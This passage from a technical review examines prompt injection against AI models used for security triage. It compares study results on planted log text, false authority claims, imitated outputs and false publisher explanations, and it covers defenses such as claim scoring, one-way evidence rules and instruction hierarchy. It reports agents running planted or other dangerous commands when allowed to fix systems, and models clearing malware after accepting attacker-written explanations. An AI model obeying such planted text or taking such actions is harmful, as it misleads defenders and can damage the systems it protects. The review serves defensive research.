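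A consultant at the security company LevelBlue put misleading text in the details of a failed login and asked a model to summarize the resulting Windows log entry. The summary correctly reported a failed login but gave the wrong computer and network address as the source. In a real attack, an analyst could investigate the wrong machine while the intrusion continued elsewhere. Microsoft decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The demonstration used a single log entry and one unnamed model, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

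Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, measured this on a larger scale by giving three production models 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained manipulative text. The manipulation succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together reduced the success rate to 8.4%. But these figures combine four aims: concealing activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. They don't show how often a malicious entry passed as harmless, or whether the type of answer made a difference.

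### Labels, summaries and recommendations compared

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) kept the model the same and varied the kind of answer they asked for. For each test, they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords or break into a database through a website. They added misleading text to one field of each malicious entry, then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label each entry, summarize it or recommend a response.

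The added text was a direct command, a false claim of authority, an imitation of trusted output, or an instruction disguised as encoded data. The researchers tried each kind with four setups:

- a plain prompt;
- a prompt that marked each field and described its contents as untrusted data;
- the same prompt with a filter that removed suspicious phrases;
- the marked prompt with answers restricted to a fixed set of labels or prewritten sentences.

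With three types of answer, this made 48 conditions (4 × 4 × 3). An attack counted as successful if the model gave a benign label, recommended no action, or wrote a summary that followed the planted text, left out the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the entry contradicted.

The table gives attack success rates with the plain prompt, followed by those with restricted answers.

| Added text | Label | Summary | Recommended action |
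|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of trusted output | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Disguised instruction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct commands never changed a label in any of the four setups. Disguised instructions never worked either, which suggests that the model rarely missed these attacks on its own and that the other kinds of text caused nearly all the failures.

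The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with restricted answers. These averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, so an attacker who used only the more effective kinds would have a success rate considerably higher than 11.8%.

Restricting the model's answers to a list of permitted labels was the strongest defense on average, but not in every case. False claims of authority changed 15% of labels when the prompt only marked the fields, and 33% when the researchers also restricted the answers. Pandey and Bhujang point out that restricting the output cannot stop the model from giving weight to a false claim. The model then picks the wrong label from the list.

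### What a summary can leave out

With the plain prompt, imitations of trusted output made 96% of summaries misleading, but Pandey and Bhujang recorded no explicit benign labels among them. One example they print uses the word "benign", so their count may have missed a few. Even so, most of the misleading summaries evidently omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act.

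A model writing a summary selects which details to include and how to express doubt, and misleading text can influence both. For example, a summary might describe an attempt to break into a database as a request to a company's website. This would be accurate, but an analyst who read only the summary would have no reason to open the log. Software that searched summaries for the word "benign" would miss the problem too. A wrong label is easier to find because a defender can compare it with the correct one.

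*Agentic Cloud Decoys* warns that a generated report may repeat the attacker's framing, and that analysts may believe invented details because the rest of the report is well supported. LevelBlue's summary, for example, would have been hard to doubt because it correctly gave the time, the type of login and the reason for the failure.

The exact rates from *Poisoning the Watchtower* are unlikely to hold for current models. The paper tested one old, small model on synthetic logs, and its attacker never revised the text after a failure. Such findings also age quickly, since the paper's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of malicious entries under the plain prompt, but the real figure was zero. The difference between commands and plausible claims does seem to persist in newer models, as Canale's tests with Gemini 4 showed.

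### Recommendations that a model can carry out

In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, recommendations were on average no easier to manipulate than labels. But a manipulated recommendation can have more serious consequences, especially if the model can carry it out.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this with AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. Eight models read 32 logs containing planted commands, five times each. In one condition, the prompt told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. In another, it told the model to report its findings and not carry out any fixes. Shah's software intercepted every command, so none ran.

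| Model | Attempted the planted command when allowed to fix | When told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Asking the model only for a report prevented most of the harmful actions, but Shah counted the commands the model ran and didn't count misleading reports. A model that didn't run a planted command could still have recommended it to the person reading the report.

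Recognizing the manipulation did not always stop a model from acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 115 of the 160 trials in which it had permission to fix problems. It never tried the planted command, but in 31 trials it attempted other commands that Shah classified as dangerous.

### Fixed answer formats

A system can also require its model to fill in set fields instead of writing freely. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) tested agents that investigate computers after a suspected break-in. The computer contained misleading text meant to hide a malicious scheduled task, a program set to run at a certain time. Nakajima worded the request in four ways, from a structured form to a casual question, and ran each version 50 times with each of four models.

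| Wording of the request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured form | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual question | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The structured form did far better for most models, but the format may not be the only reason. It also came with step-by-step instructions and named several signs of malicious activity to look for. Its sample answer was a suspicious verdict, which may have made the models more likely to give one. The published results include no harmless computers, so they cannot show whether the form made models flag everything.

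A fixed format more clearly benefits the system that receives the answer. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that free text can carry an injected command from the first model to the second, but a true-or-false value cannot. The value can still be wrong, though, and in triage a wrong verdict may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Some systems, including the one Canale tested, require the model to cite evidence for its verdict. The models in those tests cited only events that were in the evidence, but they still dismissed real attacks.

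Citations are still useful, because an analyst or a program can check whether a benign verdict depends on text the attacker could have written. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite specific fields to support any benign judgment. The triage design in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* similarly requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to keep it open.

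### How MARS scores a list of claims

In the designs above, the model makes the final judgment. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested a system in which the model reads the evidence and lists what it finds, but fixed rules calculate the verdict. The system comes from 78ResearchLab, which also ran the *ALIBI* experiment on false explanations.

MARS first extracts a program's structure, imports, strings and signature information, along with possible web addresses and matches to known malware patterns. It stores this evidence so that every model and method receives the same material.

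The model then returns a list of claims, each making one point about the program. It assigns each claim one of eleven categories and a severity from 1 to 5. The prompt requires the model to distinguish what it observed from what it inferred. For example, networking functions show that a program could contact another computer, not that it did.

Each category has a weight, which Choi set in advance. Suspicious system functions have a weight of 2.2, signs that the program tries to survive a restart (persistence) 2.0, and network indicators 1.0. Benign indicators, such as a trusted signature or a known publisher, have a weight of −1.5. A multiplier m(s) adjusts the weight for severity:

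| Severity s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier m(s) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

If claim c has category weight w(c) and severity s(c), the file's total score is

S = Σ w(c) × m(s(c)),

summed over all the claims. The tested rules ignore the model's stated confidence, which a false explanation can lower without changing a verdict.

Finally, MARS labels the file benign if its score is below a threshold t, suspicious if it is from t up to 2t, and malicious if it is 2t or more. If the model makes no claims, the verdict is unknown. Choi chose t separately for each model using 197 other files, because models differ in how many claims they make and the severity they assign to them. The chosen values ranged from 1.75 for Qwen3.5-397B to 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

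Suppose a model makes three claims about an invented program:

| Claim | Weight × multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| It imports functions often used to tamper with other programs (severity 4) | 2.2 × 1.25 | 2.75 |
| It contains a setting that would start it after every reboot (severity 3) | 2.0 × 1.0 | 2.00 |
| It appears to come from a known publisher (severity 3) | −1.5 × 1.0 | −1.50 |
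| **Total** | | **3.25** |

Under GLM-5.2's thresholds of 3.025 and 6.05, this program is rated suspicious. If the model had given the publisher claim a severity of 5, the claim would have contributed −2.25, lowering the total to 2.50 and making the verdict benign.

A false explanation can still work under the fixed rules. If the model accepts a false publisher name as a benign indicator, the rules subtract points for it. But an analyst can see exactly how many points they subtracted, and the defender can change the rules, for instance to count a publisher claim only when other software has verified the signature.

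### Accuracy on 1,195 files

Choi compared this method with simply asking the same models for a label. The test used 597 Windows and 598 Linux programs, about half of them malicious. An answer counted as correct if it labeled a harmless file benign, or a malicious file suspicious or malicious. For each model, the comparison includes only files for which both methods gave a usable answer.

| Model | Direct label | Scored claims | Difference in points |
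|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

Direct labels were more accurate than claim scoring for all six models, but the kind of extra error that claim scoring caused varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 298 of the 300 malicious Windows programs when it gave a label, but only 173 when the rules scored its claims. For Gemma4-31B, claim scoring raised the share of Windows malware caught from 76.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised the share of harmless Windows programs flagged from 1.7% to 27.6%.

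Direct labels still did better for every model when Choi set the thresholds using the correct answers, so poorly chosen thresholds do not explain the gap. Direct labels may do better because the score simply adds the claims together, whereas a model that gives a label can take into account that two findings are harmless separately but suspicious in combination.

The high accuracy of direct labels is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. On the Windows files, a simple classifier that used only a program's processor type, size, randomness, packing and signature status did slightly better than the six models' direct labels on average. Most of the malware in the collection was built for older 32-bit processors, unlike most of the harmless software. When Choi compared programs built for the same type of processor, direct labels were still more accurate on average than claims, so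 this imbalance does not explain their lead.

The result may not apply to every model or every way of scoring claims. An older model, Gemma3-27B, was 16.3 points more accurate with scored claims, because it flagged many harmless files when asked for a label. Unlike the tested version, the deployed version of MARS discounts claims that lack support in the evidence.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) suggests that intermediate findings can help if the model still makes the final decision. Its prompt told the model to assess factors such as intent and possible harm, then reconsider, before deciding whether a message was an attack on an AI system. With every model tested, this prompt gave better results than an OpenAI prompt that asked directly for a verdict. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the task was not malware triage. But the result raises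 the possibility that MARS loses accuracy because of its scoring rules, not because it asks for claims first.

### Missing and misleading evidence

Choi also altered the stored evidence for 182 files and reran three of the models, mainly measuring recall, the share of malicious files that the system flagged. When Choi removed the indicators that MARS's conventional detection rules look for, recall fell by 29.2 percentage points with scored claims and by 10.0 with direct labels. The conventional rules on their own had caught 34.1% of the malware and now caught none.

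A likely reason is that each missing indicator can remove a claim and the points that claim would have added toward the threshold. A model that gives a label can still recognize the file from what remains. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

Adding harmless-looking material lowered recall by 4.4 points with direct labels and had no clear effect with scored claims. This is the only alteration against which scored claims may do better, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

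Text resembling instructions had no clear effect on average with either method, but it greatly weakened one model's detection under claim scoring. Gemini 2.5 Flash had flagged 44 malicious files before the text was added and missed 28 of them afterward, while GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64 that it had flagged before. A defender who relied on the average would have badly underestimated the risk of using Gemini.

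Choi changed the evidence but not the programs. A real attacker might be unable to remove some of those indicators without breaking the malware. But a real attacker could also adapt to the scoring rules, which these tests did not cover.

### Decisions that can be inspected and rerun

MARS calculates its verdict from the claims it stores, so anyone who has the claims and the rules can repeat the calculation. When a model instead gives a label with a written explanation, the explanation may sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached the label.

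Choi reproduced every verdict exactly from 9,456 stored results, including 2,366 from two models that could no longer be queried because their provider had withdrawn them. When Choi applied the deployed version's rules to the same claims, only 49.5% of the verdicts stayed the same. A defender can therefore revise the rules and see the effect at once, but the verdict also depends heavily on the choice of weights and thresholds.

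Fixed rules give the same score whenever the claims are the same, but a model may make different claims when it reads the evidence again. Choi ran three models ten times each on 59 files, giving 177 combinations of model and file. The decision about whether to flag the file was the same all ten times in 157 combinations with direct labels, but in only 137 with scored claims. Direct labels are not fully repeatable either. Canale found that a small Gemini model gave identical verdicts when it triaged the same 169 alerts twice, but Gemini 4's answers could vary even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

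For a system that closes items automatically, 4 to 21 points of accuracy is a lot to give up for a verdict that an analyst can recalculate. A SOC could use the direct label for the verdict and make a second model call to produce a list of claims to store beside it, but those claims would not show how the model arrived at the label. Claim scoring makes more sense where the defender expects to revise old decisions. If a SOC discovered that attackers had been faking publisher names, it could change one weight and rescore every file whose claims it had kept. With labels alone, it would have to run all those files through a model again, and the model that judged them might no longer be available.

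## Weighing evidence that the attacker may have written

In the MARS test, a claim that a program came from a known publisher lowered the program's score by a preset amount. How much a reassuring claim counts should instead depend on how often attackers fake such claims. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

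The rule is simplest with odds. If 10% of the files that reach a triage system are malicious, the odds of malice are 1 to 9. For a piece of evidence E,

P(malicious | E) / P(benign | E) = [P(malicious) / P(benign)] × [P(E | malicious) / P(E | benign)].

The left side is the odds of malice after taking E into account. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or the odds before considering E. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often E appears with malicious items divided by how often it appears with benign ones. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of malice and a ratio below 1 lowers them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Its ratio is 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

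Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file has prior odds of 1 to 9 of being malicious and behaves in a way that is 30 times as common among malicious programs as among harmless ones. The probability of malice rises to 77%. The file also contains an unverified statement that it is a security product. A defender who has mostly seen this statement in real security products might give it a likelihood ratio of 1/20, which would lower the probability to 14%. But if attackers copy the statement as often as honest makers include it, the correct ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 77%. A verified signature from a known security company is much harder to fake, and a ratio of 1/120 for it would lower the probability from 77% to about 3%.

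| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of malice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Suspicious behavior | 30 | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| Behavior and the statement, taken at face value | 1/20 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Behavior and the statement, if attackers copy it equally often | 1 | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| The same, plus a verified signature | 1/120 | 1 to 36 | 3% |

The statement loses much of its value as evidence well before attackers use it as often as honest developers do. Suppose 40% of harmless programs that behave this way contain it.

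| Malicious programs that contain the statement | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/20 | 14% |
| 10% | 1/4 | 45% |
| 40% | 1 | 77% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 83% |

The statement is worded the same in every row. Only the attackers' habits differ, and the file gives a model no information about them. In the last row, attackers use the statement more often than honest makers do, so it is a reason for suspicion.

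Each ratio is conditional on the evidence considered before it. The ratio for the statement has to compare malicious and harmless programs that show the suspicious behavior. Malware in general may rarely pose as a security product, but an attacker whose program records keystrokes has a particular reason to present it as one. The ratio for the signature has to compare malicious and harmless programs that share both the behavior and the statement.

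Ignoring who wrote the evidence does the most damage when the same person wrote several pieces of it. If the statement appears in both the strings and the metadata, a defender who counted it twice, with a likelihood ratio of 1/20 each time, would lower the probability that the file is malicious from 77% to 0.8%. But the second copy adds almost no evidence, because an attacker who can write the first can also write the second. Naive Bayes spam filters have this weakness because they treat each word as independent evidence.

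### Claims that cost nothing

Economists have long studied when to believe someone who benefits from being believed. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will always claim to be able. The employer then learns nothing from her claim, which in Bayesian terms has a likelihood ratio of 1.

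A malware author wants a benign verdict whether or not it is true. The honest maker of a security product wants the same verdict, and either of them can write the same sentence to support it with almost no effort.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender and a receiver whose interests partly overlap. The sender knows the truth and sends a message to the receiver, whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when their interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands. Farrell and Rabin explain why vagueness helps. In their example, Sally may want to seem slightly more able than she is, but if the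 next category up would get her a job she can't handle, she is better off telling the truth.

A software company that wants to keep its customers may shade the truth about its product rather than lie outright. An attacker shares no such interest with the defender, so limiting the attacker to vaguer claims would not make its choice among them more honest.

These models describe an equilibrium, in which everyone has already adapted to everyone else, and triage has probably not reached one yet. Talos found only 84 samples with text meant to influence automated analysis, so an ordinary product description may still be more common in harmless files than in malicious ones. But a defender who becomes less suspicious of files with such descriptions gives attackers a reason to copy them.

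Farrell and Rabin observe that people usually start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A triage system also has to take that second step.

### Signals that cost an attacker more

Actions can also convey information. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education can reveal a worker's ability even if it teaches nothing useful. In its example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to an employer, and each worker in the other is worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

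The less productive workers will skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. However expensive a signal is, it therefore works only if it costs less for the people it is supposed to identify.

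Text in a file fails this test because attackers can write it as easily as honest makers can. A long record of ordinary use on many computers does much better, because an honest company builds one up by selling its product, while an attacker would have to distribute harmless software for years. A verified signature is also harder for attackers to get than for honest makers, but attackers sometimes steal signing certificates or obtain them by fraud, so the example gives the signature a ratio of 1/120 rather than zero.

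Spence uses "signals" for characteristics that people can change and "indices" for those they cannot. Malware has few true indices, but the behavior it needs to achieve its purpose is close to one. A program that steals saved passwords has to read them somehow, whatever its metadata contains.

### Claims that the defender can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into two groups. One follows Crawford and Sobel, and the other, which began with Grossman and Milgrom, assumes that people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can check what they say.

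In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a label truthfully promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Without a label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number. When a guarantee would cost nothing, Grossman's buyers treat a claim without one as if the seller had said nothing.

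Milgrom reaches a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavorable, and the salesman responds by revealing everything relevant. In another version, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better. A model should therefore give even true evidence less weight if the attacker chose which parts of it the model would read.

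A program's publisher is one of the easier things to check. If a large security company signs all its products, defenders can recognize them by the signature. When a program is labeled as that company's but lacks its signature, this is strong evidence that the label is false, and the program deserves more suspicion than one with no publisher named.

Extreme skepticism would be a mistake for unsigned programs in general. Small developers may not want to pay for a signing certificate, so a missing signature alone is fairly weak evidence of malware. Extreme skepticism makes sense in these models because disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding information.

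When a quality is too costly to describe or verify, the seller in Grossman's model can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which the buyer will notice later. Warranties are of little use in triage, because an attacker will not be around to honor them.

### How a useful sign wears out

In Spence's model, employers revise their beliefs as they see how the people they hired turn out. The market reaches equilibrium only when those beliefs lead to results that confirm them. A similar cycle can make a sign less useful in triage. Defenders notice that a phrase or file property is common in harmless items and treat it as reassuring. Attackers then copy it, and its likelihood ratio moves toward 1. Cylance treated material from a video game as reassuring, and this failed in much the same way once researchers discovered it.

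A SOC gets worse feedback than the employer in Spence's signaling model, who eventually learns how productive each worker is. When a triage system closes an item as benign, usually nobody finds out whether the verdict was right. Malware that gets a benign verdict by copying a phrase from harmless files may then be recorded as another harmless file containing that phrase. As more attackers copied the phrase, the SOC's records would make it look like stronger evidence that a file is harmless, even though it had become weaker evidence.

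To correct this, analysts can examine a random sample of closed items. If 2% of them are malicious, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At an hour per item, that would take about 150 hours, and estimating the ratio for a particular phrase would take far more. The SOC would also have to repeat the sampling, because attackers can change their habits.

### A one-way rule for unverified text

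A simpler policy is to let unverified text raise suspicion but never lower it. The system replaces any likelihood ratio below 1 with 1 when an attacker could have written the evidence. The defender no longer has to estimate how often attackers copy a reassuring claim, and attackers cannot improve their chances by adding one.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a malware classifier that withstands manipulation. The first uses only features that are hard for an attacker to change. The second uses only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, together with a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a feature increases. The paper also proves that every robust classifier can be expressed as a monotonic one if its features are processed in the right way.

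An attacker may be unable to remove a suspicious string but can easily reduce its share of the file by adding other text. A one-way rule therefore has to count suspicious passages rather than measure their share of the text. Otherwise, an attacker could still make a phishing email look benign by adding pages from a novel.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the drawbacks of such a rule. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, about one in ten malicious. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated the detectors every month with 400 newly labeled apps, and reported results for July 2022 through December 2024. Their one-way detector, MalSets, rates every feature of an app on 200 scales and keeps only the highest value on each. It then adds these values using weights that are never negative, so extra features can raise an app's score but cannot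 lower it.

The simulated attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. With full knowledge of the detector, they could get past a version without the one-way constraint using 96.5% of the malware it had originally caught. They never got any malware past MalSets. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test condition | Without the one-way constraint | MalSets |
|---|---|---|
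| No manipulation | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Attackers stop once the app passes | 36.7 | 38.4 |
| Attackers also try to keep the app from being selected for labeling | 30.3 | 38.4 |

Without manipulation, the constraint lowered the F1 score by a fifth, because genuine signs of harmlessness no longer counted either. It lowered the scores of three other types of detector by 23%, 37% and 65%. MalSets outperformed the unconstrained detector only under attack, and in those tests the attackers modified every malicious app. If only a few attackers manipulate their files, the unconstrained detector may do better overall.

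How much accuracy a detector loses by ignoring reassuring evidence also depends on how much other evidence it has. A one-way detector, whose score can only rise as features are added, has to score a harmless app at least as high as a malicious one if the harmless app has all the same features. According to Herzog and colleagues, this problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every feature. A triage system that collects plenty of incriminating evidence therefore has less need for reassuring text.

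Results on other data vary widely. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, with a false positive rate under 2%. It also cites an earlier monotonic classifier that detected only 62% of malware over time in a collection of more than 1.1 million programs.

These classifiers' guarantee covers only additions, so it would not stop an attacker who found a way to remove incriminating features without breaking the program. None of them is a language model, and a language model has no equivalent of a weight that can never be negative. A prompt can state the one-way rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still cleared 15 of 35 malicious files after a similar warning. Rules outside the model are easier to enforce. In the MARS example with the severity-5 publisher claim, the score would rise from 2.50 to 4.75 and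 the verdict would change from benign to suspicious if the claim were ignored until other software had verified it.

A one-way rule also makes a system too suspicious on average, because text can raise the estimated probability of malice but even honest descriptions can't lower it. The defender can compensate by raising the score needed to flag an item, but then the system will miss more malware.

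### Security tools and quoted injections

Some harmless items contain the text that should raise suspicion. A malware scanner may store phrases from known prompt injections so that it can search for them. A phishing-awareness page may truthfully describe itself as training, and a research article may quote a malicious instruction in full. Under a strict one-way rule, where an item's text can raise suspicion but never lower it, a system would count this text against each item and give no weight to the true explanation.

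How serious this is depends on whose files and emails the system examines. Suppose that 1 in 100 phishing emails contains text addressed to an AI model, as does 1 in 10,000 legitimate emails at an ordinary company. The likelihood ratio is then 100. At a security company where employees often forward research, the share of legitimate emails with such text might be 1 in 200, for a ratio of 2. Microsoft's figure that 90% of reported emails are false alarms gives prior odds of phishing of 1 to 9. The text would then raise the probability of phishing to 92% at the ordinary company, but to 18% at the security company. These frequencies are also invented, and a defender would have to measure the real ones locally.

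The best reply to the objection is that a system can respond to suspicion by verifying an item rather than blocking it, starting with the easiest check. If a scanner contains quoted injections, software can check the scanner's signature almost instantly. For a training page, the system can look up whether the employer or a known training company owns the domain. *ALIBI* similarly argues that a cautious system can label uncertain cases suspicious, as long as unverified explanations do not produce benign verdicts.

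In *ALIBI*, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did part of this checking itself. When it kept its malicious verdict, it treated the program's self-description as a reason for suspicion and compared the program's imports with what the claimed product would need.

An unsigned tool from an independent researcher may fail every automatic verification check and have to wait for an analyst, so much of the delay falls on honest people without an established reputation. The rule also lets an attacker who can write to a log or comment on a legitimate page add suspicious text there, which could make harmless items look malicious and waste analysts' time. This is another reason to limit what suspicious text can trigger by itself.

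### Base rates and the cost of errors

The same evidence can justify different conclusions depending on the base rate, the share of all incoming items that are malicious. A file whose behavior has a likelihood ratio of 30 has a 77% probability of being malicious if one file in ten is malicious, but only a 3% probability if one in a thousand is.

Base rates can be far below one in ten. In VirusTotal's one-day test of new Apple programs, antivirus engines flagged about 1 in 149. If that was the true share of malware, a program showing the suspicious behavior would have only a 17% probability of being malware. At this rate, even a good classifier would mostly flag harmless files. The EMBER2024 classifier's 94.48% detection rate and 1% false positive rate give a flag a likelihood ratio of about 94, which would raise the probability to only 39%.

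What to do at a given probability depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that a missed attack costs 1,000 units, an analyst's check costs 50, and blocking a harmless program costs 300. If p is the probability of malice and the analyst is always right, the expected costs are

close the item: 1,000 × p

send it to an analyst: 50

block it: 300 × (1 − p).

Closing an item has the lowest expected loss when p is below 5%, and blocking it does when p is above 83%. Between those thresholds, the item should go to an analyst. The program from the first example therefore goes to an analyst when p is 77%, and the system can close it when p is 3%, after verifying the signature.

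Taking the security-product statement at face value lowers the probability to 14%, which is still high enough to send the program to an analyst, though perhaps further down the queue. Counting the statement twice lowers it to 0.8%, and the system closes the file without anyone looking at it.

These thresholds only make sense for real probabilities, and a model's stated confidence may not be one. Some of Canale's small models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. Before a SOC closes items above a certain confidence, it has to check how often verdicts at that level are right, using items whose true status it knows. It has to repeat the check when the base rate or the attackers' methods change.

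The right threshold also depends on the computer. If a missed attack on an important server would cause a loss of 2,000 units instead of 1,000, closing the alert has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of an attack is below 2.5%. The signed program, at 2.7%, would then go to an analyst.

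## Pipeline designs that limit what the content can change

A threshold for closing items protects a SOC only if attackers cannot push an item below it by adding a few sentences. Defenders can limit the influence of an item's text at several stages, from when the evidence collector reads the item to when somebody closes it. No safeguard is reliable on its own, and most add cost, delay or work for analysts.

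### Marking text and ranking instructions

Marking an item's text as untrusted data, as InjectDefuser does, adds almost no overhead. It helped in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests but was not enough on its own. They recommend also escaping the raw text, which means rewriting special characters so that nothing in the text can be mistaken for the markers around it.

AI companies also train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's instructions above anything in a file or web page. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced this "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) recounts that they made models more robust by training them on artificial conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a newer dataset for this training.

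Ranking helps when a model would otherwise obey a command in the item, but it does little against false explanations, which give no commands.

Published results often make defenses look better than they are, even against commands. Researchers commonly test a defense on a fixed list of known attacks, which can make robustness seem "deceptively easy" to achieve, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). An adaptive attacker sees how the system responds and revises the text. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small Qwen model. Averaged across defenses, the highest attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an evaluation in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defenses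 tested.

Even the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, was vulnerable. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. None of these general evaluations used triage tasks, and their adaptive attackers got feedback that someone sending phishing emails to a company would rarely have.

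*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defense that worked used ordinary code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Triage systems cannot copy this defense directly, because code can search an answer for a known secret but cannot detect a wrong verdict the same way. Code can, however, check whether an item meets set conditions before the system closes it.

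### Screening for text addressed to an AI

A pipeline can also search for manipulative text before the triage model reads the item. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis et al., 2026) tested two ways of doing this on simulated SOC alerts. One used fixed rules in the log-collection software to look for known phrases, unusual encodings and excessive length. The other used a language model, Gemma 3 12B, to check each alert for attempts to give a model instructions.

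The rules caught 3 of 20 planted injections, and the model caught 18. The rules are fast, use little compute, and stop oversized text from filling the model's context window. The model's check requires an extra call for every alert, and the attacker's text can mislead this check too, because the model has to read the text to judge it. One of the two injections it missed then overrode the model's instructions.

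Catching 18 of 20 injections is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. All 20 were commands or attempts to change the model's role, so the test does not show whether either screen would detect a false explanation. Gazani and colleagues told the model not to block ordinary discussions of prompt injection, but report no false positive rate.

When Gazani and colleagues' system finds an injection, it raises a high-severity alert that records the source address and the reason for the block. Analysts would lose this clue if the pipeline silently deleted the text. Koi Security's scanner treated the text in the fake npm extension as a finding in much the same way. The drawback is extra work when security tools and research articles quote injections for legitimate reasons.

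### Provenance fields and outside checks

A screen for instructions will probably miss a false explanation, so the pipeline also needs to show the model which claims have independent support. A provenance field does this by labeling each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. Software outside the model sets these labels, so the item's author cannot control them.

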